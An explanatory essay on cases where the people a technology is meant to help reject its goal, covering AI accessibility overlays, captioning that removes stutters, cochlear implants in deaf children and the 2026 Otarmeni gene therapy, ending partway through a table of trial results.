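# When intended beneficiaries reject the help an AI system is built to give

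## What it means to dispute the goal of a helping system

Some automatic captioning software deletes the repeated sounds and words of a speaker who stutters. Many people who stutter regard stuttering as a valid way of talking and as part of who they are, so they want the option of a verbatim transcript (Tang, Lin and colleagues, *Cripping AI*, 2026), and more accurate deletion would not satisfy them.

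When engineers, doctors or public bodies build a system to help a particular group, some members of that group sometimes object to its purpose rather than to how well it works. Their objection raises the questions of whose values should set the system's aim and what should happen when the people it is meant to help reject that aim. These questions are older than AI. Deaf Americans raised them in 1991 when they protested against cochlear implants (electronic devices that stimulate the hearing nerve) for children. The same questions have since arisen over gene therapy for deafness, software that translates sign language, robots and chatbots that teach autistic people social skills, and programs that look for signs of suicide risk.

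### Objectives, proxy measures and beneficiaries

A system's objective is the result its makers design or train it to bring about, or judge it by. They can rarely measure that result directly, so they score a proxy measure instead. Clinicians usually rate the severity of stuttering by how often a person stutters and for how long, and developers of speech AI label their data in much the same way. Yet, as Tang and colleagues point out, a person can lower the count by replacing every word she is about to block on. Her score improves, but it is doubtful that she is better off, since she now has to plan her sentences around the words she avoids. The labels also depend on who supplies them. When people who stutter checked a much-cited English dataset of stuttered speech, they disagreed with the existing labels in more than a quarter of the clips.

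The intended beneficiaries are the people the makers mean to help. They may be different from the users, who operate the system, the buyers, who pay for it, and the surrogates, such as parents, who decide for someone else. When a baby receives a cochlear implant, the baby is the beneficiary, the parents consent, and an insurer or a health service usually pays. A buyer's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the beneficiaries are content, and a parent's consent does not mean the child has consented.

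### Goal, means and control

A goal dispute is a disagreement over whether the result is worth having, even if the system achieves it perfectly. The captioning case is one example, and another concerns independence, long the standard aim of assistive technology. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) analysed 90 research papers on the social side of such technology and found that the papers equated autonomy with independence, meaning doing things without relying on others. Disabled people's own accounts were more mixed. They wanted both more control over their lives and more dependable support from other people. The paper also cites research on wheelchair users, some of whom found a device not worth the effort and preferred to have a carer do the task. A trial measuring how much independence the device provides would not address their objection.

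Evidence is still relevant to a dispute over goals, because goals often rest on beliefs about facts. If a developer removes disfluencies because it believes readers cannot follow a verbatim transcript, an experiment with readers could refute that belief. But people can agree on all the facts and still want different things. They then have to argue over which goal to choose, and someone with the standing to decide must eventually do so. Sometimes each person can choose separately. A setting in the captioning software would let each speaker decide, which makes that dispute far easier to end than one over an operation on an infant.

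In a means dispute, both sides want the same result but disagree over whether the system produces it. A test can settle this if both sides accept it. The most convincing test has the beneficiaries do what they actually need to do.

In a control dispute, people disagree about who may decide, own or profit, though they may welcome the result itself. Jang and colleagues propose that designers ask "Do they get to decide?" instead of "Can they do it?" Research can show who holds the power and who collects the money, but only a new allocation of rights, such as a law, a contract, a licence or a vote on the board, ends the dispute. Participatory design, in which the people affected share in decisions, is one way to attempt this.

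Disputes about means, control and goals can be distinguished with a thought experiment. If an objection would disappear if the system worked flawlessly, it is about means. If it would disappear only if the objectors also owned and ran the system, it is about control. If it would remain even then, it is about the goal. Real complaints usually combine these objections. Critics who reject a goal also have a tactical reason to raise technical faults first, because faults are easier to prove. A developer who fixes those faults may then be surprised that the opposition has not weakened.

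### Website overlays, a dispute over means

Blind people commonly use the web through a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud and lets them move around it by keyboard. Screen readers depend on code that properly labels buttons, images and headings, and most websites have faults in this labeling. An accessibility overlay is a plug-in that a site owner adds to repair these faults automatically, without permanently changing the site's code.

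accessiBe, a company founded in Israel in 2018, sold an overlay called accessWidget, in most cases on a plan costing $490 a year. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against the company, which the US Federal Trade Commission issued in April 2025, accessiBe advertised that "one line of code" would meet 30% of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the prevailing international standard, immediately. AI would then take care of the remaining 70% within 48 hours.

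Many blind users had a different experience. *For Blind Internet Users, the Fix Can Be Worse Than the Flaws*, a New York Times report by Morris, described Patrick Perdue, a radio enthusiast who shopped regularly at one equipment dealer's site until the dealer installed accessiBe's overlay. After that, his screen reader could no longer find the shopping cart or the checkout button. More than 700 accessibility advocates and web developers signed an open letter urging organisations to stop using such tools. David Moradi, chief executive of the overlay company AudioEye, gave Morris the vendors' best argument, that only automation could repair millions of inaccessible sites. He added that it would improve with time.

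None of the blind critics in this dispute objected to the aim. At its convention, the National Federation of the Blind (2021), a membership organisation of blind Americans, condemned the overlay companies' marketing as misleading, but said in the same resolution that "any solution which gives the blind true nonvisual access is welcome". Bryan Bashin, who headed an organisation for blind people in San Francisco that had sued a software company over a product with an overlay, told Morris he expected AI to get this right eventually, which would remove his objection.

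The dispute was also partly about control. The Federation complained that the companies had not meaningfully consulted blind people, and it demanded that users be able to tell when an overlay is running and switch it off. A few weeks earlier, its board had revoked accessiBe's sponsorship of the convention, partly on the ground that the company dismissed what blind experts told it.

The argument was about performance, so researchers could test it. CREATE's *Accessibility overlays can make websites less accessible* (2024) summarises a survey and interview study of blind and low-vision users. Of the 34 who rated an overlay's effectiveness, 16 chose "not at all effective" and 3 chose "very effective"; 42% of respondents had stopped using sites with overlays. The sample was small, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to take part.

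The laboratory evidence is harder to dismiss. In *Evaluating AI-Powered Website Accessibility Overlays*, Hartman and Gorichanaz (2025) built two websites with known errors, added three different overlays and checked the results with automated tools and by hand. The automated tools reported an improvement, but testing with a keyboard and a screen reader showed that major errors remained. In a fuller account, *Future Imperfect?*, Hartman and Gorichanaz (2026) found severe errors even on pages that an overlay reported as "100% compliant", although the overlays did correct some simpler faults, such as missing image descriptions. The automated score was a proxy for usability, and it rose while the pages stayed hard to use. In the Law Office of Lainey Feingold's *Why Accessibility Overlays Don't Work* (2026), Alison Walden and Matt Vitale report similar results for US state government websites.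 They found that overlays left the common problems unsolved and sometimes broke parts of a site, and that fewer states were using them a year later.

The legal outcome was narrower. In January 2025 the FTC announced a proposed settlement with accessiBe, which it finalized by a 3–0 vote after a public comment period. The agency alleged that the company's claim of WCAG compliance was false, misleading or unsubstantiated, and that it had passed off paid reviews as independent. In one of the FTC's examples, a screen reader would have described a picture of meat fillets as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate". The FTC also alleged that accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly all the sites they checked. No court ruled on the allegations. The order requires the company to pay $1 million and bars it from claiming that its automated products can make any website compliant unless it has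 evidence. accessiBe says in *Making the internet more accessible for everyone* that it admitted nothing, that outdated information and possibly flawed testing were to blame, and that it could not reproduce many of the errors.

The Federation's president backed the order in *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission Regarding the accessiBe Consent Order* (Riccobono, 2025). But the order chiefly protects buyers. The FTC may use the $1 million to refund consumers, who here are the site owners, and the order doesn't require any of them to repair a page. accessiBe points out that no customer has lost a court case because the widget failed to support a site's accessibility. That is a real measure of success for a site owner worried about lawsuits, but it has little to do with whether Perdue can find the checkout button.

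### Three views of disability

Better software could end the dispute over overlays because everyone involved wanted blind people to be able to use websites. When people disagree about the goal, it is often because they have different ideas of what a disability is.

In the medical model, disability is a defect in the person, to be treated or compensated for. The model has no founding text, and its name comes largely from critics, who use it for an assumption they find throughout medicine and rehabilitation. Jang and colleagues see it in the US Technology-Related Assistance Act of 1988, which defined assistive technology as tools to "increase, maintain, or improve functional capabilities". Critics usually object that the model attributes difficulties to the body when the surroundings create them. Tang and colleagues give the example of Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts where hearing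 and deaf people both used to sign, so a visitor who could not sign was the one at a disadvantage.

The social model locates disability mainly in barriers that society could remove. The Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS), a British group of disabled people, set it out before it had a name. The central claim of UPIAS's *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1975) is that "it is society which disables physically impaired people". This depends on separating an impairment, such as legs that do not work, from a disability, such as exclusion from a building that has only stairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* treats that distinction as the main difference between the medical and social models. It also records a long-standing complaint that the tradition concentrated on physical conditions and neglected intellectual and psychiatric ones, which is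 a limitation when the dispute is about autism or suicidal thoughts.

A more familiar criticism is that the social model leaves out the body, since chronic pain would still hurt in a society without barriers. In *Disability as Subordination*, Livesley (2025) defends a related theory against the same objection and argues that the social model commits its adherents to less than people often suppose. The modest form of the model, which claims that barriers cause much of the harm, is compatible with wanting treatment too.

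Many Deaf people reject the label of disability and describe themselves as a linguistic and cultural minority. Lower-case "deaf" commonly refers to hearing status and capital-D "Deaf" to membership of a signing community with its own culture, though Tang and colleagues write "deaf" throughout because they regard the identity as fluid. The minority view gained scientific support in the 1960s, when the linguist William Stokoe showed that American Sign Language has its own structure and vocabulary. Until then, hearing educators had mostly dismissed signing as a poor substitute for speech and pressed deaf children to lip-read and talk. The standard criticism of the minority view is that linguistic minorities normally pass their language from parent to child, but most deaf children have hearing parents who do not sign. A deaf baby therefore belongs to the minority only if someone brings the baby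 into it. Also, a person who loses her hearing at sixty has usually lost something, whatever language she speaks.

Better hearing is a natural objective on the medical model, captions and interpreters on the social model, and a signing school on the minority view. None of these views settles the choice, though. A parent can fully accept the social model and still want an implant for a child, because the barriers will probably not be removed in time. Some philosophers hold that disability by itself makes nobody worse off (the mere-difference view), while others suspect that contented disabled people have adjusted their wishes to limited options (adaptive preferences).

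### How the choice of weights decides a result

Suppose a health service compares two programmes for young deaf children and scores the children's speech and signing out of 100. All the numbers here are invented. Programme A concentrates on speech and averages 80 for speech and 10 for signing. Programme B teaches both and averages 50 and 85. To name a winner, the service has to combine the scores. Let *w* be the share of the total weight that speech carries, so that signing carries 1 − *w*:

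- Programme A: 80*w* + 10(1 − *w*)
- Programme B: 50*w* + 85(1 − *w*)

A scores higher than B when 30*w* is greater than 75(1 − *w*), so the weight on speech, *w*, must be above 75/105, or about 71%. For the same children, B wins by 67.5 to 45 with equal weights, and A wins by 66 to 57 with 80% of the weight on speech.

More research on the same programmes would not remove the need to choose *w*. If a larger trial put A's speech score at 90, the crossing point would fall to about 65%, and the service would still have to decide whether to set *w* above or below that point. A programme that scored higher on both counts would win at every weight, so searching for one may be a better use of money than a long argument about *w*. Adding up the scores is also a choice. A service could instead require at least 40 points in each language, which would rule out A whatever the weights.

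A clinic that tests only speech has in effect set *w* at 100%, perhaps without anyone there discussing it. The child is too young to be asked, and adults can have good reasons to disagree about the figure. Hearing parents who do not sign may want it high because they want to talk with their child, while a Deaf adult who spent her early years straining to follow speech may want it low.

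## Cochlear implants in deaf children, 1990 to today

A hearing aid makes sound louder, which does little for a child whose inner ear barely registers sound. A cochlear implant stimulates the hearing nerve directly. The child wears a microphone and a speech processor, which turn sound into electrical signals and send them through the skin to an implanted receiver. The receiver passes the signals to a row of electrodes inside the cochlea, the coiled organ of the inner ear, where the electrodes replace the function of missing or damaged sensory cells. The signal is coarser than natural hearing. *Cochlear Implants in Adults and Children* (1995), a consensus statement from the US National Institutes of Health, reported that an implant seemed to need at least four to six separate channels. A child born deaf has to learn a language from this signal, usually with years of training, and without the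 memory of sound that helps an adult who went deaf at fifty fill the gaps.

Children learn a first language most readily in about their first five years, so surgeons want to operate early, and the minimum age in the United States has kept falling. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices there, set it at two years in 1990. The FDA lowered it to 18 months in December 1997, according to Beudamed, a database that copies FDA records. *Early Hearing Detection and Intervention* (2001), a teleconference transcript from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives the limit as 12 months. The manufacturer MED-EL announced that on 26 November 2025 the FDA had approved its implant for younger babies. The new minimum is seven months, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*, and babies under a year must be profoundly deaf in both ears.

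The parents of a deaf seven-month-old have to decide for her whether she gets an implant, because much of the benefit would be gone by the time she could decide for herself. About 95% of deaf children have hearing parents. *Children With Cochlear Implants* (Christiansen and Leigh, 2004) reports a 1999 survey by Gallaudet University, a university for deaf students, which 439 parents of implanted children answered. About half had met no deaf adult before deciding. Spoken language was the main reason for 52% of the parents, safety or awareness of surroundings for 25%, and the child's own wish for 6%. One father said, "Until she's 18, I'm God," though he accepted that his daughter might throw the device away at that age.

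### The approval of 1990 and the objections of 1991

Since 1985, the FDA had allowed implants for adults who lost their hearing after learning to speak. In May 1989, according to Beudamed, it received an application to sell the Nucleus 22-channel implant for children. On 27 June 1990, it approved the device for ages 2 to 17. The manufacturer, Cochlear Corporation, had submitted results from 200 children. The FDA's advisory panel required a warning on the packaging that children born deaf might get no benefit.

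On 2 February 1991 the board of the National Association of the Deaf, the country's main deaf advocacy organisation, adopted a reply drafted by a task force under Harlan Lane. The reply, *Cochlear Implants in Children* (1991), condemned the approval as unsound "scientifically, procedurally, and ethically", and set out its objections under those three headings.

Under the heading of scientific errors, the association argued that nobody had shown a material benefit for children who were born deaf or became deaf very early. It saw no evidence that implants would help them perceive speech, learn English or do better at school, and it thought many would hear more with ordinary hearing aids. It also said nobody had studied whether years of speech training would delay signing, or what life would be like for a deaf adult who had grown up with an implant. Much of this was a fair description of the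 evidence in 1991. Karen Kirk, an implant specialist who spoke at the CDC teleconference ten years later, called the early results very modest. The first children to receive implants were mostly over five, and they could pick up rhythm and some vowels but seldom understood speech by listening alone.

On procedure, the association complained that the FDA had formally consulted ear surgeons, hearing scientists, manufacturers and parents, but no organisation of deaf people. It said the omission was due to "gross ignorance" if it was an oversight, and was an offence against American values if it was deliberate.

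The ethical section mixed moral principles with claims that a survey could check, as the table shows.

| Claim in the 1991 paper | Heading there | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| There is no evidence that early-deafened children gain in speech, English or schooling | Scientific | Empirical |
| Nobody has studied the child's later quality of life | Scientific | Empirical, with a value judgement about what to measure |
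| The FDA formally consulted no deaf organisation | Procedural | Procedural |
| Deaf adults of this kind, when offered an implant, overwhelmingly decline | Ethical | Empirical |
| Parents are often poorly informed about deaf people's lives | Ethical | Empirical |
| Experimental surgery on children is offensive when no life is at stake | Ethical | Value |
| Society should not alter a child biologically to move her from a minority to the majority | Ethical | Value |

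A perfect implant would weaken every objection except the one about minorities. The association wrote that this objection would hold even if the operation lightened the burdens of belonging to a minority. The objection is therefore to the goal of implantation, and critics later extended it into charges of ethnocide. The claim about experimental surgery weakens as the surgery becomes routine and its benefits become clearer.

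The association wanted the FDA to withdraw its approval and change how it evaluates implants for children. It asked the federal institute that funds deafness research to study the children who already had implants, including their mental health and social adjustment. It wanted the institute to stop paying for implants in early-deafened children until those results were in, except in small, tightly controlled studies. It wanted researchers to involve deaf leaders and to test whether children could follow ordinary conversation in moderate noise. It asked hospitals to refuse to implant early-deafened children and to give a copy of the paper to parents who asked for the operation.

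### How public bodies answered, and how the association changed its position

About twenty French objectors, including parents, linguists and members of a group called The Angry Deaf, took their case to the national ethics committee. They wanted it to treat implants in children who had not yet learned to speak as experiments, which would have required prior review by research-ethics committees. The national committee's rapporteurs consulted surgeons and deaf associations, and met the objectors with a sign-language interpreter present.

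CCNE's *Opinion on cochlear implants in prelingual deaf children* (1994) conceded that doctors had followed the children for four years at most, and that nobody knew whether they would acquire enough spoken language to support their mental development. While that uncertainty lasted, the committee recommended combining the implant with sign language, which a child can begin to learn at about age one. It also wanted parents to hear about sign language and deaf associations. It rejected signing alone because that would deprive children of the chance to speak, and it turned down the request for prior ethics review because the health ministry had already commissioned studies of the results.

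The committee could take this position without deciding whether deafness is a defect. But it based its recommendation on uncertainty about implants, so good results from implants would weaken the case for signing. Anyone who valued sign language for its own sake would need a different argument.

The NIH held its conference in May 1995 and asked a narrower question. Its 14 panellists were one public representative and specialists in ear surgery, audiology, speech pathology, paediatrics, psychology and education. They heard data from 24 experts. The panel did not directly address how children acquire sign language. It offered its findings to families "whose philosophy of communication is dedicated to spoken discourse", in effect leaving each family to decide whether spoken language was the goal. For families who chose it, the panel concluded, implants were now an established option. Children's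 speech one year after surgery was twice as intelligible as that of profoundly deaf children generally, and it kept improving. Results varied greatly, and nobody could predict them for a particular child. The panel said that the decision belonged to the parents and that doctors had to tell them about alternatives such as sign language. It also noted that specialists did not agree on what counts as a successful implant user.

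In October 2000 the association replaced its 1991 paper. In the new statement, which the CDC transcript reproduces, the association recognised the right of parents to make informed choices, respected their choice to use implants, and described the implant as a tool. It dropped the calls to withdraw approval and to refuse surgery, along with the argument against moving a child out of a minority.

However, it had not accepted the medical view. It insisted that a child with an implant is still deaf, and it objected to doctors and journalists who treat deaf people as needing to be "fixed". It still thought parents could reasonably decline an implant. It asked families to keep signing after surgery and to meet successful deaf adults. It also repeated its demand for long-term research, now specifying that the research be independent of manufacturers.

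Opinion at Gallaudet moved in a similar way. Christiansen and Leigh surveyed students, staff and alumni there in 2000, and 54% of deaf respondents agreed that the university should do more to attract students with implants. But 63% of deaf respondents, compared with 31% of hearing respondents, rejected a proposal to encourage staff to speak while signing for those students' benefit. Deaf respondents were willing to admit implant users as long as the university kept working in sign language.

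No single organisation speaks for everyone with hearing loss. Audism Free America, an activist group that republished the National Association of the Deaf's 1991 paper, petitioned the FDA in 2009 for an independent investigation of implants in children. The Canadian Association of the Deaf does not object to adults choosing implants, and says an implant does not lessen a child's need for the full range of options, including sign language. The International Federation of Hard of Hearing People (IFHOH) takes nearly the opposite position, objecting in its draft *Cochlear Implant Policy Paper* (2021) that far too many people who could benefit have no implant.

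### What the implants achieved

The association acknowledged in 2000 that implants deliver the sensation of sound, but how much spoken language a child develops from it varies enormously. *Forecasting Spoken Language Development in Children With Cochlear Implants*, published in December 2025, covers 278 children in Chicago, Hong Kong and Melbourne. Among Chicago children learning English, the mean score rose from 75 before surgery to 292 three years afterwards, though some of that rise would have come with age anyway. The standard deviation at three years was 129, so a child one standard deviation below the mean scored about 163 and a child one above it about 421.

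The Melbourne scores were adjusted for age, with the average for hearing children set at 100. The mean there rose from 74 to 85 in two years, then fell to 70 in the third. The two cities' results are compatible because a child can learn new words every month and still fall further behind hearing children, who are learning faster. So a clinic that reports raw gains and a Deaf critic who reports the gap can both be right about the same child.

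Long-term results vary in a similar way. *Speech Perception Development From Childhood to Adulthood Following Pediatric Cochlear Implantation* (Kao, Wiseman and colleagues, 2026) combines the results of 22 tests on 294 patients of one Nebraska hospital between 1992 and 2024, and describes wide variation in how speech perception develops. All the tests took place in quiet, although classrooms and playgrounds are rarely quiet and the association had asked for tests in noise in 1991.

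Some children do very well. *Teenagers and Young Adults with Cochlear Implants*, a 2025 study, followed people aged 12 to 22 who had received a first implant at 16 months on average. All but one communicated in spoken language, and those who had surgery earlier tended to understand language better a year later. These results are close to a best case, because only 50 of the 109 eligible people took part, all of them had attended mainstream schools, and their parents were highly educated.

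Most deaf and hard-of-hearing children still miss the spoken-language milestones for their age, even with modern technology, according to the studies reviewed in *Learning a Sign Language Does Not Hinder Acquisition of a Spoken Language* (Pontecorvo, Higgins and colleagues, 2023). Clinical researchers, meanwhile, have largely moved on from asking whether to implant. *Benefits of bilateral cochlear implantation in children* (Zhuchkova, Remacha and colleagues, 2026), for instance, reviews trials and other studies of whether children do better with two implants than with one.

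Evidence on schooling is older and rougher. In the 1999 survey, parents judged 59% of implanted children to be behind hearing classmates in reading and 37% to be behind in mathematics. About 40% had a sign-language interpreter at school. The typical child in the accompanying interviews had received the implant at four, so children implanted at one today probably do better than these figures suggest. Two-thirds of the parents were very satisfied, and 62% wished they had acted sooner. Christiansen and Leigh acknowledge that the sample leaned towards people who favoured implants. Fewer than a quarter of the parents who received a questionnaire returned it, and parents with bad experiences were hard to recruit.

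The gap in evidence on quality of life that the association identified in 1991 persists. The NIH panel reported less loneliness and depression among adults with implants, but found that research on children lagged behind. The British Deaf Association (2025), reviewing the evidence on early signing, still found few long-term studies of deaf children that recorded whether they had signed early. It suspects that funders' preferences explain some of the gaps. Parents' satisfaction cannot replace such studies, because the parents chose the operation.

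It is also hard to know how many children stop using their implants, because clinics supply most of the data and families who give up on the device have little reason to keep visiting. Christiansen and Leigh came across some children who had stopped and were doing very well at school.

The surgery carries a modest risk. A French study by Parent and colleagues found complications in 6.85% of 5,728 patients of all ages who received implants between 2012 and 2016, and in about 7.5% of children implanted between the ages of one and two. The researchers called the operation safe at every age. In *An approach designed to fail deaf children and their parents*, Humphries, Mathur and colleagues (2024) do not dispute the findings, but suspect that the study missed some complications in children because they doubt that doctors can detect dizziness in a one-year-old.

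### The language-deprivation argument

The dispute now centres on the association's warning that speech training might delay signing. Humphries, Kushalnagar and colleagues (2012) set out this concern most fully in *Language acquisition for deaf children*. They argued from child development and explicitly set aside the question of whether implants threaten Deaf communities.

Children pick up a language without lessons if the people around them use one that they can perceive. This ability gradually declines from about the age of five, and a child who has no language by then may never be fluent in any. An implant gives some deaf children enough access to speech to learn it and others too little, and doctors cannot reliably predict which will happen. By the time it is clear that speech has not developed, the best years for learning a language may have passed. A deaf child can see a sign language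 from the day of diagnosis. Humphries and colleagues conclude that families should sign from the start, with or without an implant.

Language deprivation is the lasting harm caused by having no fully accessible language in early childhood. It is almost unknown among hearing children, except in cases of extreme isolation or abuse. Humphries and colleagues link it to poor literacy, disordered memory and weak number skills.

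The argument is that signing gives the child a first language even if the implant works badly, though the family will have spent effort on a second language if it works well. Because the harm of having no language may be permanent, signing could be worth that effort even if implants failed fairly rarely. But this holds only if signing does not make the implant less likely to succeed, and if hearing parents can sign well enough for a child to learn from them.

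The second condition is hard to meet because parents have to learn the language during the same years the child needs it, and few do. In a 2009–10 survey cited in *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills*, 5.8% of hearing parents in the US reported using American Sign Language (ASL). But *Language and Cognitive Development in Bimodal Bilingual Deaf Children in Hearing Families*, a 2025 paper, describes research in which deaf children of hearing parents kept pace with a comparison group in ASL vocabulary if their exposure began by six months. Those families were probably unusually committed, so the result is better evidence of what is possible with support than of what happens in an average household.

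Advocates also overstate how well anyone has measured the harm. The National Association of the Deaf's *Implications of Language Deprivation* puts the share of deaf children deprived of language at "perhaps as many as 70%". Its source is a Boston University magazine article, *Many deaf children—perhaps as many as 70 percent—are deprived of language*, which is weak evidence for a national figure. Humphries and colleagues (2024) link deprivation to poverty and unemployment, but say they deduce this from statistics on deaf people in general. Discrimination by employers would produce some of the same pattern. The argument about children's development is much stronger than these estimates.

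In *Deaf children need language, not (just) speech*, Hall, Hall and Caselli (2019) propose a different objective, which they call global language proficiency: every deaf child should master at least one language on time, whichever it is. In the invented comparison of two school programmes, a service had to decide how to weight speech and signing. Under this objective, it would look at the higher of each child's two scores and count the children who scored low on both. The averages in that example do not show this count, and neither do most published studies of implanted children, because researchers seldom test signing.

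### Whether signing helps or hinders an implanted child

The best-known study of whether signing makes an implant less likely to succeed was disputed. *Early sign language exposure and cochlear implantation benefits* (Geers, Mitchell and colleagues, 2017) followed 97 implanted children through elementary school and compared families who did not sign, families who signed at first and then stopped, and families who signed for three years or more. Near the end of elementary school, over 70% of the children whose families did not sign had age-appropriate spoken language, against 39% of those with the longest exposure to signing. Listeners could understand 70% of the speech of children whose families did not sign and 51% of the speech of children who had signed. The researchers concluded that parents' signing brought no advantage.

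As a possible explanation, Geers told Education Week (2017) that parents who sign a great deal may not give the child enough listening practice. *Should all deaf children learn a sign language?*, a 2015 ethics discussion in the journal *Pediatrics*, includes the same argument for intensive exposure to speech. In a university press release on Medical Xpress, *For children with cochlear implants, oral communication may provide better outcomes* (2017), the research team recommended using the findings to counsel families. Andrea Warner-Czyz, one of the researchers, said that if parents want a child who communicates by speech and keeps up with hearing classmates, signing may not be the easiest route. Her advice depends on that goal, and a family that wants its child to have both languages has a different one.

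"Age-appropriate" here meant scoring no more than one standard deviation below the average for hearing children, as about 84% of hearing children do. A rate of over 70% is therefore fairly close to normal, while 39% is far below it. Results on the earlier test were worse. Hall and colleagues point out that 49% of the children without signing, the best-performing group, then scored below the 16th percentile, about three times the expected rate. Even if those children later caught up, they had spent important years without full command of any language.

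Several groups wrote to *Pediatrics* in reply. Martin, Napoli and Smith, in *Methodological Concerns Suspend Interpretations* (2017), proposed that cause and effect might run the other way, since parents whose child is doing badly with the implant have a reason to start or continue signing. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 families sign at first and that signing has no effect on speech. Sixty of the children do well with speech and 40 do badly. If 45 of the 60 successful families stop signing, but only 10 of the 40 struggling ones do, then 82% of the children who stopped signing speak well (45 of 55), compared with 33% of those who continued (15 of 45). Comparing the two groups would show a gap of almost 50 percentage points that signing did not cause.

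This explanation applies most obviously to families who stopped signing and those who continued, but it could also apply to the group that never signed. Martin, Napoli and Smith noticed that the study reports no families who began signing only after the implant had disappointed them. If the analysis left out such families, the group without signing had lost some of its weakest speakers. The study also excluded 40 eligible children for lack of follow-up data.

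Geers and colleagues reported that their groups did not differ before implantation. Critics replied that the groups were too small for real differences to reach statistical significance. The children who went on signing had much poorer auditory perception at the start, and their families' education and incomes also differed.

Caselli, Hall and Lillo-Martin objected in a second letter to what the study had counted as signing. The researchers counted a family as signing if the parents estimated that it signed at least 10% of the time, and they grouped ASL with invented systems that represent English words with signs. Those systems do not teach the grammar of ASL. Nobody tested how well the children signed. The study is therefore little evidence about children who master a sign language, which is what Humphries and colleagues recommend. It may still fairly describe what hearing families were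 doing at the time, which would make it relevant to counsellors advising such families.

Pontecorvo and colleagues, who favour signing, studied 56 deaf and hard-of-hearing children under about five who had hearing parents and were learning both ASL and English. Children who knew more signs also knew more English words, and their English vocabularies were about as large as those in earlier reports of deaf children who were learning only English. With both languages counted together, they knew as many words as hearing children of the same age. These results make it hard to believe that learning signs crowds out speech. Pontecorvo and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not prove that signing helps speech. Attentive parents or a child who learns quickly could account for both vocabularies. The parents also supplied the word counts.

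Other favourable findings come from very small or unusual groups. *Cochlear implantation (CI) for prelingual deafness* reports that five implanted children of Deaf parents matched 20 hearing children from signing homes in English. Unlike most deaf children, those five had fluent signers around them from birth. A 2024 review in *Impact of ASL Exposure on Spoken Phonemic Discrimination in Adult CI Users* found conflicting results across studies. In one comparison of 66 children taught with speech and signs and 81 taught with speech alone, the signing group understood more spoken words, but only if they had received the implant before age five.

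Advocates of spoken language also complain of overreach. *Annotated Bibliography 2017 and earlier* (2024), from AG Bell, an organisation that promotes listening and speech for deaf children, criticises a study designed to validate a test of ASL. The study found, unsurprisingly, that children of Deaf parents scored higher than children whose hearing parents did not use ASL, and then presented this as proof that early exposure to ASL is important.

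The evidence does not show that learning a sign language well harms an implanted child's speech. It is still unclear whether it improves speech, but the case for sign language as a fallback doesn't depend on that. A randomised trial would answer the question best, but few parents would let a researcher choose their child's first language at random. A third letter to *Pediatrics* suggested a workable alternative in which researchers would measure children's exposure to ASL during a fixed early period, test how well they sign, and follow all of them regardless of what their families do afterwards.

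### What settled each part of the dispute

Evidence has shown that early-deafened children can benefit from cochlear implants. The association's 1991 claim that nobody had shown a benefit became untenable as devices improved and children received them younger. Its doubts about predicting the result for a particular child have proved better founded.

Parents decided which children would get an implant. By 2012 about 80% of deaf children in developed countries had one, according to Humphries and colleagues, and the association had long since stopped asking hospitals to refuse. This high rate is weak evidence about the goal, however, because it reflects what parents wanted. Most of those parents were hearing, and the 1999 survey suggests that many had never spoken to an adult who had grown up deaf.

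Money helped make that choice possible. The NIH panel had found that the cost of implants in adults compared well with other common procedures, and that early estimates for children also looked favourable. By June 2009, when Audism Free America was collecting signatures, Wisconsin had a law requiring insurers to cover the devices. Sign language has had less institutional support. Only 1–2% of deaf children worldwide are educated in a sign language, according to figures Hall and colleagues cite. A family may therefore find it easier to get the surgery than to find a fluent signer to teach them.

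The complaint about procedure remains unresolved. In its statement on language deprivation, the National Association of the Deaf still asks that deaf adults be among a family's first contacts after newborn screening and hold leadership posts in the screening system. Advice on signing has also been slow to change. In 2024, Humphries and colleagues saw little evidence that practice had shifted since their first paper. They do not object to implants when the child also learns a sign language.

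The argument about minorities subsided without being settled. The association accepted implants in 2000 partly because it regarded the children who had them as still deaf, and so as possible members of the signing community. That reasoning is harder to apply to gene therapy, which aims to make a deaf child hear without a device.

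## Gene therapy for deafness and the Deaf response in 2026

On 23 April 2026 the FDA approved Otarmeni, a gene therapy made by Regeneron. Some of the children who received it can now hear whispers without an implant. The therapy is therefore a good test of what the dispute over implants was about. If a treatment works far better than the early implants did, objections about performance should fade, and objections that stay as strong as before were about something else.

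### What Otarmeni does and whom it suits

Inner hair cells in the cochlea need a protein called otoferlin to pass sound signals to the hearing nerve. A child who inherits two faulty copies of the OTOF gene lacks working otoferlin, so her ear detects sound but the signal does not reach the nerve. Hearing aids do not help, because making the sound louder does not get the signal to the nerve.

Otarmeni gives the inner hair cells a working copy of the gene. Two batches of modified virus carry it into the cochlea, where their contents combine. The surgeon drills through the bone behind the ear and infuses about a quarter of a millilitre over 16 minutes, once per ear. A treated child will not pass the new gene on to her own children.

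Few people can receive the therapy. *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (Liang, 2026), the FDA's explanation of its decision, estimates that about 50 of the 3.6 million babies born in the United States each year have the condition. It also reports that genes cause about half of deafness present at birth, and that OTOF mutations account for 2% to 8% of inherited cases without other symptoms. OTOF mutations therefore cause at most about 4% of all deafness present at birth.

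Regeneron supplies Otarmeni free in the United States, though Xtalks' *Otarmeni Gene Therapy Wins Landmark Approval for Hearing Loss* notes that families may still face charges for the procedure. In August, a Wisconsin children's hospital said it was the first US centre to use the drug outside a trial, according to WMPL's *Children’s Wisconsin delivers first FDA-approved gene therapy for genetic hearing loss* (2026).

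### The CHORD trial and its denominators

The evidence comes from one ongoing trial, CHORD, which had treated 24 children aged 10 months to 16 years by the time of the approval, 10 in one ear and 14 in both. The trial had no control group, so the FDA compared the children with records of more than 200 people with the same condition, whose hearing did not improve without treatment. This is reasonable evidence that the drug works, since nobody expects a profoundly deaf ear of this kind to recover on its own. But it doesn't show whether the drug works better than an implant, which is what most parents need to know.

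The researchers measured the quietest sound each child could hear, averaged over four pitches, so a lower number means better hearing. All the children started above 90 decibels. The main target was 70 decibels or lower after 24 weeks. A level of 45 is enough to hear soft conversation, and 25 counts as normal hearing. People cite three success rates, each with a different basis.

| Figure | Children counted | When | What counted as success |
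|---|---|---|---|
| 11 of 12 improved | The 12 in an October 2025 report | Varying follow-up | A "clinically meaningful" improvement |
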